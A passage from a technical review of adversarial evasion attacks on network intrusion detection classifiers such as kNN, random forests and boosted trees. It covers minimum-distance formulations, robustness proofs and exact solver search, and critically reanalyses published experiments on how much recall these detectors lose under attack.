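When one record in ten is an attack, the missed attacks lower accuracy by 5.8 points and the extra false alarms lower it by 3.6. When one in a thousand is an attack, the missed attacks lower accuracy by only 0.058 points and the extra false alarms by 4.0, so nearly all of the fall comes from false alarms. In a million such records, analysts would have to check 50,350 alarms to find 400 attacks, compared with 10,970 alarms to find 980 attacks before the evasion.

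### The smallest change that flips a kNN label

The attack formula of Biggio and colleagues fixes a budget and looks for the lowest score within it. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, look instead for the nearest input $\mathbf{x}'$ to which the classifier $c$ gives a different label:

$$\min_{\mathbf{x}'}\; d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\mathbf{x}')\neq c(\mathbf{x})$$

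The solution gives the record's minimum evasion distance. A perfect attacker evades the classifier whenever the budget exceeds this distance. Recall then falls to the share of attack records that the classifier flags and whose minimum evasion distance is greater than the budget. A less skilled attacker leaves recall higher, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust.

Take kNN with $k=3$ and two features on the same scale. The training data has attacks at (1,1), (1,2) and (2,1), and harmless records at (4,4), (5,4) and (4,5). A new malicious record at (2,2) has the three attacks as its nearest neighbours, so kNN flags it. To evade detection, the attacker has to move the record until at least two of its three nearest neighbours are harmless.

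If the attacker moves the record from (2,2) straight towards (4,4), the label flips just past (3,3). At (3,3), the nearest neighbour is (4,4), and the other two harmless records are exactly as far away as two of the attacks. If the attacker can change only the first feature, the label flips just past (3.5, 2), where the harmless record at (5,4) becomes closer than the attack at (1,2). Neither route is the shortest. Where the first feature $x$ is at least as large as the second, $y$, the boundary is the line $2x+y=9$, and the point on it closest to (2,2) is (3.2, 2.6).

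Which change counts as smallest depends on the measure of distance. Kantchelian and colleagues use four:

| Measure | What it adds up | Nearest point on the boundary | Distance from (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | Number of features changed | (3.5, 2) | 1 feature |
| $L_1$ | Sizes of all changes | (3.5, 2) | 1.5 |
| $L_2$ | Straight-line distance | (3.2, 2.6) | 1.34 |
| $L_\infty$ | Largest single change | (3, 3) | 1 |

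(The layout is symmetric, so swapping the two coordinates gives equally good points.) Each measure reflects a different assumption about which changes are hard for the attacker. $L_0$ suits an intruder who controls few fields but can set them freely, and $L_\infty$ suits one who can alter every field a little.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, test kNN with a simple attack that moves a record toward the closest training record with the other label. In this example, the attack would have to move the record a distance of 1.41, about 5% farther than necessary, so a test using it would slightly overstate the classifier's robustness.

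Scaling affects evasion as well as accuracy. If a kNN classifier uses raw values, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, an attacker may evade it by matching the byte counts of ordinary traffic without changing the rest of the record.

### Why more training data doesn't make kNN robust

Wang and colleagues also proved that if $k$ stays fixed as the training set grows, the minimum evasion distance shrinks to zero wherever both labels occur with some probability.

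kNN can be accurate in a region of the feature space and still have almost no robustness there. Suppose 95% of the records in the region are attacks and 5% are harmless, mixed at random. With $k=3$, the chance that at least two of the three nearest neighbours are harmless is about 0.7%, so kNN labels almost the whole region "attack" and is right about 94% of the time. But as the training set grows, any neighbourhood of a record, however small, comes to contain many separate spots, each with its own set of three nearest neighbours. Among 400 such spots, there is a 95% chance that at least one is labelled "harmless", and the attacker only has to move the record there to evade detection.

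kNN stays robust in regions where all records have the same label, except near the edges. Records of a port scan may be in such a region. Records of an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary services are more likely to be in a mixed region, near harmless ones.

kNN can be more robust if $k$ grows quickly with the training set. For $n$ training records with $d$ features, Wang and colleagues showed that a $k$ of the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is enough for kNN to approach the robustness of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the true probability of each label at every point to pick the more likely one. That classifier isn't necessarily robust either, because its boundary may run close to many attacks.

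Wang and colleagues consider such a $k$ too large for practical use. For the public firewall file, with 65,532 records and eleven fields, the formula gives about 2,800 before multiplying by a constant. A two-label kNN classifier with $k=2{,}800$ would flag a record only if at least 1,400 of its neighbours were attacks, so it would never flag anything if the training data contained fewer than 1,400 attacks. It is an open question whether a smaller $k$ would be enough.

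The proofs assume an attacker with full knowledge, independently drawn training records and straight-line distance. The result for fixed $k$ also requires that records spread smoothly over the feature space and that label probabilities change gradually. Firewall logs violate these assumptions because they contain port numbers, many zeros and duplicate records, so the theorem explains why kNN can be fragile but doesn't predict how fragile it is on a particular log.

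### Can one changed field evade a random forest?

Suppose a forest has three trees with one test each. The first votes "attack" if a connection carries more than 5,000 bytes, the second if it lasts longer than 60 seconds, and the third if it has more than 40 packets. A malicious connection with 9,000 bytes, 90 seconds and 60 packets gets all three votes. If the attacker cuts the bytes to 5,000, one vote changes, but the forest still flags the connection by two votes to one, so the attacker has to change a second field to evade it.

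If a second test on bytes, which votes "attack" above 7,000, replaces the packet test, cutting the bytes to 5,000 changes two votes at once. The forest then labels the connection harmless.

Machlica, Bartos and Sofka (2017), in *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic*, argue that altering one feature will not evade their system. It uses forests of 40 trees and up to 290 features to classify proxy logs, the records a web proxy keeps of the requests passing through it. Each test in a tree considers only a random third of the features, so the altered feature may be missing from many trees. Machlica et al. say that in most cases the majority of trees would still vote the same way. They argue from how the forests are built and report no test with altered records.

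The argument holds only if no single field affects enough trees to change the majority, as the three-tree example shows. Random feature selection alone doesn't ensure this. A given feature has a one-in-three chance of being available at any one test, but a 98% chance of being available at least once in ten successive tests. If it separates the labels well, the training algorithm will often pick it.

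Machlica and colleagues' count of the features suggests that this happened. The length of the user agent, the text that identifies a browser or other program to a website, is among the most used features in all four detectors they list, and is the most used in the detector for automatically generated domain names. They also give it as an example of a feature that an attacker might alter, and malware can send any text as its user agent. Flow duration and the status code of the web request are also among the most used features in all four detectors.

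Their system is also vulnerable because it passes records through a chain of forests, each of which examines only what the previous one flagged. This raises precision, but an attacker has to get past only one forest to avoid detection.

One can check the argument record by record. If 32 of 40 trees vote "attack" and the threshold is one half, the attacker has to change 12 votes. Changing a feature can affect a tree's vote only if the tree tests that feature on the path the record takes through it. Changing one feature alone can therefore evade the forest only if at least 12 of the 32 trees test it on that path.

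Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, use this kind of count to rule out attacks quickly, then search the remaining cases exhaustively. They let the attacker set one or two features to any value, and measured the accuracy of ordinary random forests on three small data sets:

| Data | No change | One feature | Two features |
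|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (spam or not) | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Breast cancer | 96% | 91% | 80% |
| Wine | 98% | 87% | 15% |

On the emails, changing one feature flipped about 40% of the labels that had been correct. Changing a single feature can therefore evade a forest, although this rarely works on the breast cancer data.

However, the figures overstate the danger to a spam filter, because Calzavara and colleagues also count a legitimate email as an error if some change would make the forest label it spam. About 39% of the emails are spam, so if only spammers altered their messages, accuracy couldn't fall below about 57%. At 18% accuracy, the forest must have mislabelled at least 70% of the legitimate emails, and its recall on spam could be between zero and 46%.

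### Trees that share no fields

Calzavara and colleagues train forests in a way that guarantees the favourable version of the three-tree example. To withstand changes to $b$ features, they divide the features at random into $2b+1$ separate groups and train one tree on each group. Changing $b$ features can then affect at most $b$ trees, which leaves a majority of at least $b+1$ unaffected. They repeat this with new random groups and combine all the trees, most of which are still unaffected.

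Even if an attack leaves most of the trees untouched, the forest may still be wrong, because some of those trees may make mistakes of their own. If one of three trees already votes "harmless" for an attack, the attacker has to change only one more vote. The trees also become less accurate as their groups get smaller. With groups designed for five changed features, accuracy on the unaltered emails fell from 96% to 86%. After an attack on two features, however, accuracy was 77%, compared with 18% for the ordinary forest.

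*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) generalises the idea to other kinds of models and certifies for each input how many features can change without affecting the result. Suppose eleven trees each use a different field of the firewall file and decide by majority vote, and nine of them vote "attack". Changing one field switches at most one vote, so the attacker has to change at least four fields to reverse the result.

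Firewall logs fit this scheme badly because their fields depend on each other. Total bytes, bytes sent and packets sent may be in three separate groups, but an intruder who sends less data changes all of them, so one decision counts as three changed features under the guarantee. The guarantee would be more meaningful if fields that an intruder can't change independently, such as those for traffic volume, were in the same group. A file with eleven fields would then have only a few groups.

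### Finding the smallest change to a forest exactly

A tree only compares values with cut-offs, so many different inputs get the same result. In the original three-tree forest, reducing the bytes from 9,000 to 5,001 doesn't change the vote, but reducing them to 5,000 does. The three cut-offs divide all possible connections into eight boxes, and the forest's output is constant within each, which makes it a piecewise constant function. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use the slope to decide how to change the input.

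The boxes also make an exact search possible. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that $K$ different cut-offs on a feature divide its values into $K+1$ intervals. In the smallest successful change, each feature either keeps its value or moves just far enough to enter another interval. The number of boxes to search is therefore finite, though often huge. Eleven features with 100 cut-offs each give about $10^{22}$ boxes.

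For a single tree, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) computes the box of inputs that reach each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, and picks the nearest box with the other label. The search time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. In an ensemble, the boxes of different trees overlap, so the search has to find a combination of leaves that one input can reach in all trees at once.

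Kantchelian and colleagues leave this to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take the forest with two tests on bytes and one on duration. Let $p_1=1$ if the altered connection has at most 5,000 bytes, $p_2=1$ if it has at most 7,000 and $p_3=1$ if it lasts at most 60 seconds. Otherwise each is 0. To change as few fields as possible, the solver has to

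$$\text{minimise } p_2+p_3\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1\le p_2,\quad p_1+p_2+p_3\ge 2$$

The first constraint ensures that a connection with at most 5,000 bytes also has at most 7,000. The second requires two votes for "harmless". Since the original connection has 9,000 bytes and lasts 90 seconds, the attacker has changed the bytes if $p_2=1$ and the duration if $p_3=1$. The best solution is $p_1=p_2=1$ and $p_3=0$, which changes only the bytes. Deeper trees also need variables for the leaves and constraints that select exactly one leaf per tree.

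Which change is smallest again depends on how distance is measured. With bytes in thousands and duration in tens of seconds, cutting the bytes to 5,000 is a change of 4. Cutting the bytes to 7,000 and the duration to 60 seconds means changes of 2 and 3, a straight-line distance of 3.6. An attacker minimizing straight-line distance should therefore change both fields, although changing one would be enough.

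Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a chosen label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof translates 3-SAT into trees. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle that asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", is true. Each of the puzzle's $m$ clauses becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and $-m$ if it is false. The sum of the trees is positive only if all clauses are true, so finding an input with a positive sum solves the puzzle.

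This offers a defender little protection. An attacker already knows many inputs that the classifier labels harmless, namely ordinary traffic, and trained forests are usually much easier to search than the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Their random forest of 80 trees mislabelled only 0.2% of the test images. For 100 images that all seven models labelled correctly, the random forest and the boosted trees took the smallest changes to fool, by all four measures.

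The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because the solver found the smallest change that evades them, while the attacks on the neural network and the support vector machine were approximate and may have missed smaller changes. The researchers chose images partly because each pixel can vary independently, which isn't true of log fields.

The exact method assumes that the attacker knows the whole model, that each test in a tree uses one feature, and that the attacker can edit features directly. It allows extra constraints, for instance that exactly one of several yes/no features is set. A rule such as "bytes sent plus bytes received equals total bytes" would be harder to include, because the program records only the interval each value falls into. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that if the solver finds that no solution exists, the record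 cannot be changed to evade the model under the given constraints. A defender could use this to prove that certain attacks cannot be altered to evade the model under those constraints, but the proof may take too long. On a model that Kantchelian and colleagues had hardened against evasion, the solver was still searching after a day.

An exact search covers one record at a time. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, look at the whole input space and estimate how many boxes have a counterpart that differs only in chosen features but gets a clearly different score. Their motive is fairness, so they choose features such as race or gender. For a log classifier, one could choose the fields that an intruder controls, such as duration and bytes sent. However, the count weights all boxes equally, including those that no real connection falls into.

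The minimum distance matters less to an attacker who doesn't need to stay close to a particular malicious record. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, generated inputs near ones that the classifier had accepted, and most of them got past kNN and random forests. But they didn't check whether these inputs would still do harm, and an input that closely resembles harmless traffic may be harmless too.

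## Experiments that edit the features: measured losses for random forest, kNN and other classifiers

When researchers edit the features of attack records directly, random forests and kNN lose from a few points of recall to nearly all of it. The loss depends at least as much on the attack method and the data as on the classifier. Some attacks fail for technical reasons, which makes the classifier look much more robust than it is.

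Most of these experiments use flow records. The closest match to a firewall log is NF-ToN-IoT, a dataset of flows from internet-connected devices. Each flow has ten fields, seven of which have a counterpart in the public firewall file: the two ports, the bytes and packets in each direction, and the duration, which NF-ToN-IoT records in milliseconds and the firewall file in seconds. The other three are the transport protocol, the application protocol and the TCP flags, which are control bits that open and close connections. NF-ToN-IoT lacks the firewall file's two translated ports and its totals for bytes and packets.

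Each flow record is labeled "attack" or "harmless" rather than with the firewall's action, so an attack record whose label flips to "harmless" is a missed attack. Other flow data sets have many more fields than any firewall log, including detailed packet timing.

### Three black-box attacks on tree ensembles

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked random forests, a small neural network and XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees. They used four data sets: phishing web addresses (48 features), UNSW-NB15 (43 features of simulated network traffic), NF-ToN-IoT (10 features) and HIKARI-2021 (83 features of encrypted traffic). They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attack change each one by up to $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, testing ten values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.30. If connection times in a log have a standard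 deviation of 100 seconds, the largest value allows a change of up to 30 seconds.

They summarise the results in a Robustness Index (RI), the accuracy under attack averaged over all budgets up to the maximum:

$$RI=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

If accuracy is 96% without an attack, 60% at a budget of 0.15 and 20% at 0.30, joining these points with straight lines gives an RI of 0.59. The index includes the score without an attack, so it is higher than the accuracy at the largest budget if accuracy falls steadily.

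Against the tree ensembles, they used three black-box attacks. ZOO and Square Attack see the classifier's scores, and HopSkipJump sees only its labels.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
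| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On UNSW-NB15, the same forest looks fairly robust under HopSkipJump (0.844) and almost defenceless under Square Attack (0.184). Its accuracy under Square Attack was close to zero from a budget of 0.167 upwards. For the index to come out at 0.184, accuracy must already have averaged only about 30% over the four smaller budgets, from 0.033 to 0.133. (For ZOO on this forest, the paper's text gives 0.949 in one place, but its tables have about 0.81.)

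These figures measure a broader attack than evasion. Evasion alone can't bring accuracy near zero, so Rajhans and Khawarev must have altered harmless records too, which an intruder generally can't do. On UNSW-NB15, near-zero accuracy still implies near-zero recall. On NF-ToN-IoT, where half the records are attacks, the forest's accuracy under Square Attack averaged about 45% across the nonzero budgets, so its recall could have been anywhere from zero to 90%, depending on how many harmless records it mislabelled.

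The samples were also small. Each attack ran on 300 test records, except HopSkipJump, which ran on 120 because it needs many queries. At an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points with 300 records and 9 with 120. The difference between 0.793 and 0.805 for the forest on phishing data is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but a gap as wide as 0.184 to 0.844 is far too large to be chance.

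### Why ZOO finds almost nothing on boosted trees

ZOO estimates the slope of the classifier's loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its score is. It changes one feature $j$ by a small amount $\delta$ and computes

$$\hat g_j=\frac{L(\mathbf{x}+\delta\mathbf{e}_j)-L(\mathbf{x})}{\delta}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_j$ means that only feature $j$ changes. After repeating this for the other features, it moves each of them in the direction that increases the loss.

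On a tree ensemble, this estimate is usually zero. In the earlier three-tree example, testing 8,999 bytes instead of 9,000 changes no vote, so the estimate doesn't show ZOO that going down to 5,000 would change one. ZOO's steps on XGBoost are therefore close to random.

Square Attack works without gradients. It makes large random changes to several features at once and keeps those that increase the loss. A large change can cross several cut-offs. HopSkipJump first finds where the label flips by repeatedly halving an interval, then tests random points near that boundary to choose its next direction. Rajhans and Khawarev limited it to eight rounds of 20 points each, which is probably too few for 40 to 80 features. On NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten features, it did nearly as well as Square Attack.

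ZOO didn't fail for lack of queries. On the phishing data, it had about 980 per budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and raising its number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change XGBoost's RI. Over five runs with different random seeds, the gap between XGBoost's RI under ZOO and under Square Attack averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on all four data sets.

ZOO does somewhat better against random forests. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to averaging over trees, which makes the score smoother. The score still moves in steps, but their forests had deeper trees than their XGBoost models, so a small change to a feature was probably more likely to cross a cut-off.

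Their neural network is another example of how a weak attack can make a classifier look robust. Because a neural network has a slope, they used two white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every feature by the full budget in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slope after each, which normally makes it the stronger attack. But on UNSW-NB15, where the network's clean accuracy was 0.774, PGD was weaker, with an RI of 0.733 compared with 0.692 under FGSM.

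Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, so PGD couldn't use most of a budget of 0.30. This is a simpler explanation for PGD's result than the paper's, which is that PGD cuts off steps that overshoot small budgets. In a separate test, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered PGD's RI from 0.761 to 0.679, below the 0.713 for FGSM.

An attack that doesn't change the label may still mislead an analyst. Rajhans and Khawarev also used SHAP, a method that shows how much each feature contributed to a classifier's score. ZOO changed these contributions for XGBoost even when the label stayed the same, so an analyst could get a correct alarm with the wrong explanation. It is less clear which kind of ensemble has more stable explanations, because the paper's stability index measures each model's change relative to that model's own maximum. On HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, XGBoost's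 explanations changed about ten times as much as the random forest's, yet XGBoost got the better stability score.

### Fifteen classifiers and one substitute model

An attacker who can't query the detector may use a transfer attack, which alters records to fool a substitute model and then tries them on the detector. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested this on 6.3 million flow records from several networks, 18% of them attacks. The substitute was a neural network with two hidden layers. Eight methods, including FGSM, PGD, ZOO and HopSkipJump, each altered 25,653 attack records in the test set to make the substitute classify them as harmless. Alatawi left the harmless records unchanged and gave the altered ones to fourteen other classifiers.

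The published recall under attack is a mixture, because the test set contained 230,879 unaltered attacks alongside the 205,224 altered ones. If $R$ is the recall on unaltered attacks and $R_{\text{mix}}$ the published figure, the recall on altered attacks alone is

$$R_{\text{alt}}=\frac{436{,}103\,R_{\text{mix}}-230{,}879\,R}{205{,}224}$$

The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless records labelled correctly. These values are accurate to about two points because the published figures are rounded.

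| Classifier | Balanced accuracy, before | Balanced accuracy, mixed | Recall, before | Recall, mixed | Recall, altered attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 96% | 91% | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 95% | 89% | 91% | 80% | 68% |
| Linear support vector machine | 83% | 78% | 82% | 73% | 63% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 96% | 87% | 94% | 76% | 56% |
| AdaBoost | 93% | 84% | 93% | 75% | 55% |
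| Logistic regression | 81% | 75% | 78% | 67% | 55% |
| XGBoost | 98% | 86% | 97% | 74% | 48% |
| Naive Bayes | 70% | 67% | 54% | 48% | 41% |
| CatBoost | 98% | 84% | 97% | 69% | 38% |
| Single decision tree | 98% | 84% | 97% | 69% | 38% |
| Extra trees | 98% | 84% | 97% | 68% | 35% |
| Random forest | 98% | 82% | 97% | 65% | 29% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 69% | 66% | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 66% | 48% | 97% | 61% | 21% |
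| Substitute neural network | 95% | 78% | 92% | 57% | 18% |
| Average | 89% | 79% | 87% | 67% | 44% |

(LightGBM, AdaBoost, XGBoost and CatBoost are all versions of boosting. Extra trees are like a random forest with more randomly chosen cut-offs. The two discriminant analyses fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class.)

The random forest was among the best classifiers before the attack, but its recall fell by 32 points in the mixed figures, the third-largest loss after those of quadratic discriminant analysis and the substitute. On altered records alone, it missed 71% of attacks, although the alterations were not designed for a random forest.

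The average recall of 44% means that 56% of altered attacks evaded detection. Alatawi gives the same figure in the body of the paper, but the abstract gives 41%. The 56% understates what a competent attacker could do, because it averages over strong and weak methods. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point on the substitute's decision boundary, had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the classifiers. HopSkipJump averaged 53%, and ZOO had a lower success rate.

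Adding altered attacks also raised the share of attacks in the test set from 18% to 30%, which by itself raises precision. This probably explains why the linear support vector machine's F1 score, averaged over both labels, rose from 0.76 to 0.77 under attack even though its recall fell by nine points. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of attacks. It fell by half as much as recall for nearly every classifier, as expected when the false-positive rate stays the same.

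Alatawi also reports a "Robustness Index", but it combines balanced accuracy, F1 and the attack's success rate, so it isn't comparable with the index of the same name in the previous experiment.

### kNN under attack

Neither of these 2026 experiments includes kNN. Two older ones do, and both compare it with a random forest.

Mari, Zinca and Dobrota (2023), in *Development of a Machine-Learning Intrusion Detection System and Testing of Its Performance*, used NSL-KDD, an old collection of connection records with 41 features. They altered the attack records with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network rewrites the records and another learns to imitate the detector's labels. The imitator has a gradient even if the detector doesn't, so the first network can use it to learn which changes evade detection. The method can therefore be used against kNN and random forests. They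 kept certain features fixed for each kind of attack so that the record would still describe that attack.

They trained the rewriting network with two common training algorithms, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). These are the shares of attack records that each detector put in the right category:

| Attack | Detector | Unaltered | Altered, Adam | Altered, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for open services | kNN | 74% | 64% | 33% |
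| | Random forest | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| | Neural network | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Denial of service | kNN | 89% | 4% | 34% |
| | Random forest | 92% | 7% | 56% |
| | Neural network | 93% | 0% | 0% |

kNN did worse than the random forest in every column, although sometimes only slightly. Which training algorithm made the better attacker changed from row to row. Against kNN, SGD worked better for probes and Adam for denial of service. Anyone who had tried only Adam on the probes would have concluded that kNN loses ten points, when the loss was at least 41.

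The detectors chose among four kinds of attack and harmless traffic, so an attack placed in the wrong category could still raise an alarm. Of the roughly 8,100 denial-of-service records altered with Adam, the random forest labelled only 7% correctly, but it labelled another 1,886 as probes. If any attack label counts as a detection, its recall was around 30%. Counting this way makes little difference for kNN, which labelled 95% of these records harmless.

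Elsewhere in the paper, the forest recognises 99.9% of unaltered probes. That result covers 62,987 records, half of the NSL-KDD training file, so it may well come from the same half that the forest was trained on. Using 99.9% as the baseline would make the forest's loss on probes look about 15 points larger than it was.

Mari and colleagues started from a $k$ equal to the square root of the number of records, which would be about 250 for half the training file. Their kNN classifier was still vulnerable to attack, and this $k$ is far below the theoretical requirement. With the 31 features they used after preparing the data, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives about 4,600 before multiplying by a constant.

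Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used $k=3$ and tested eleven classifiers on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. They altered only malicious records and only the features they considered changeable, 29 in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15. They allowed most of these features only to increase, reasoning that an attacker can add empty packets but may not be able to leave out real ones. They didn't require the changes to be small, because a network record, unlike an image, doesn't have to look unchanged to a human.

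They compared four ways of finding alterations. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates candidate records and keeps the best. Particle swarm optimisation moves many candidates towards the best ones found so far. The third was a generative adversarial network, and the fourth simply tried random changes 250 times per record. The table converts their evasion rates to recall:

| Data | Classifier | Unaltered | Particle swarm | Genetic algorithm | Adversarial network | Random changes |
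|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | kNN | 65.5% | 45.4% | 31.8% | 51.7% | 30.7% |
| | Random forest | 62.2% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 14.1% | 54.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | kNN | 96.2% | 76.4% | 34.7% | 95.8% | 89.4% |
| | Random forest | 99.4% | 90.5% | 68.7% | 69.4% | 54.0% |

On UNSW-NB15, kNN's recall fell by 61 points under the genetic algorithm and by less than one point under the adversarial network. The comparison with the forest isn't quite fair, because the first two searches targeted a vote of four classifiers that included kNN but no forest, which made them transfer attacks on the forest.

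On NSL-KDD, random changes degraded kNN's performance slightly more than any of the optimised attacks. On UNSW-NB15, they were also the most effective method against the random forest. Many records apparently lie so close to the boundary that repeated attempts matter more than a sophisticated method, although the random search did use the voting classifiers' score to pick the best of its 250 attempts.

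The same experiment is relevant to Machlica and colleagues' argument that random feature selection protects a forest. Bagging also combines many trees trained on different samples, but it ordinarily considers all the features at each split. On UNSW-NB15, the bagged trees caught 97.1% of unaltered attacks but at most 2.2% of altered ones, whichever method Alhajjar and colleagues used. The random forest caught at least 54% of the altered attacks. Random feature selection may explain the difference, but the vote that guided the attacks included a single decision tree, which resembles bagged trees more than it resembles a random forest.

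### Is a random forest stable or brittle?

Mari and colleagues concluded from the probe results that random forest seems more suitable against generated attacks. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their forest's accuracy on unaltered test records was 99.98%, the highest of three classifiers, but it fell to 26.8% after an FGSM attack with a budget of only 0.01 standard deviations. A neural network's accuracy was still 95.5% at the same budget, although the attacker had full access to the network and only transferred the altered records to the forest.

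| Budget, FGSM | Random forest | Feed-forward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 26.8% | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 0.05 | 26.6% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| 0.1 | 26.6% | 49.5% | 51.3% |

(The paper calls the feed-forward network convolutional, but describes six fully connected layers.)

Raj and colleagues attribute the random forest's losses to the cut-offs in its trees, which a tiny change can cross, whereas a neural network's score changes gradually. The cut-offs are a real weakness, but they can't be the whole explanation. LightGBM also consists of trees with cut-offs, and it kept the highest recall of all fifteen classifiers in Alatawi's experiment. In Mari and colleagues' experiment, the neural network did worse than the forest every time.

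The forest's accuracy of 26.8% is very close to the share of harmless records in the test set, 26.9%. Labelling every record harmless would also give a weighted F1 of about 0.114, close to the forest's 0.116. The forest therefore seems to have called almost every record harmless, which would put its recall on harmful records near zero and explain why larger budgets did no further damage. However, Raj and colleagues write that the forest also failed on harmless traffic, which doesn't fit this explanation. Resolving the conflict would require the full confusion matrix.

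The choice of fields may explain why such a small change was enough. The 30 inputs included the time of the record and an identifier for the individual flow. In a laboratory data set, attacks run at set times, so a forest can learn which minutes belong to which attack. If the times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a record by 14 minutes, possibly out of the attack's time slot. If there were a million flow identifiers numbered in sequence, the same change would move a record by about 2,900 places. An evasion attack on a forest that relies on such fields tests how well the forest memorised the timetable. Raj and colleagues don't report which fields the forest used most, so this explanation is a guess.

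Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because fewer things change. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, changing only the attack moved the forest's RI on UNSW-NB15 from 0.844 to 0.184. The data mattered just as much. The forest scored 0.793 on phishing addresses under Square Attack with the same budgets. It was far more robust than XGBoost on that data, but less robust than XGBoost on UNSW-NB15.

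Budgets are harder to compare across papers, partly because of scaling. Rajhans and Khawarev measure changes in standard deviations, as do Raj and colleagues. Alatawi rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and doesn't list the budgets. If the largest connection in a log carried a gigabyte, a change of 0.01 on that scale would be ten megabytes, more than most connections carry. Even so, budget can't explain the conflicting results. The forest that collapsed did so at a budget of 0.01 standard deviations, while another forest still scored fairly high on phishing data at a maximum budget thirty times larger.

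The results for random forests on network traffic agree better if one takes the most damaging attack in each experiment:

| Experiment | Data | Before | After the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajhans and Khawarev | UNSW-NB15 | Accuracy 96% | Accuracy near 0% |
| Alatawi | Flows from several networks | Recall 97% | Recall 29%, average of eight attacks |
| Mari and colleagues | NSL-KDD, denial of service | Right category 92% | Right category 7% |
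| Raj and colleagues | Traffic of connected devices | Accuracy 99.98% | Accuracy 27% |
| Alhajjar and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | Recall 99% | Recall 54% |

Every experiment found a large loss, and the reports of stable performance come from weaker attacks or easier data. A random forest may well resist attack better than a single tree or a set of bagged trees, but none of these results supports relying on it against an attacker who can edit the features freely. Whether real traffic could produce the edited records is a separate question.

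### Losses to evasion and losses on another network

A detector can also lose recall when no one is trying to evade it, because its operator installs it on a network unlike the one it learned from. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, measured the losses from evasion and from a change of network for the same detectors. They compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that reads each flow record as text. They trained both on flow records from either UNSW-NB15 or CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which come from different institutions, using equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows.

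For the evasion test, the researchers moved each attack record $\mathbf{x}$ part of the way towards $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the average of the harmless training records:

$$\mathbf{x}'=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{x}+\varepsilon\,\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the distance to the harmless average that a feature's value moves, unlike the budgets in standard deviations. If an attack connection has 9,000 bytes and the harmless average is 4,000, then $\varepsilon=0.2$ gives 8,000 bytes. The attack changed 23 of 29 features, kept fields such as the protocol unchanged, and rounded packet and byte counts to whole numbers. It did not alter harmless records.

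The table shows each detector's results at the value of $\varepsilon$, up to 0.7, that degraded it most. The paper gives some of these results directly, and the others follow from its F1 scores, balanced accuracy and false-positive rates.

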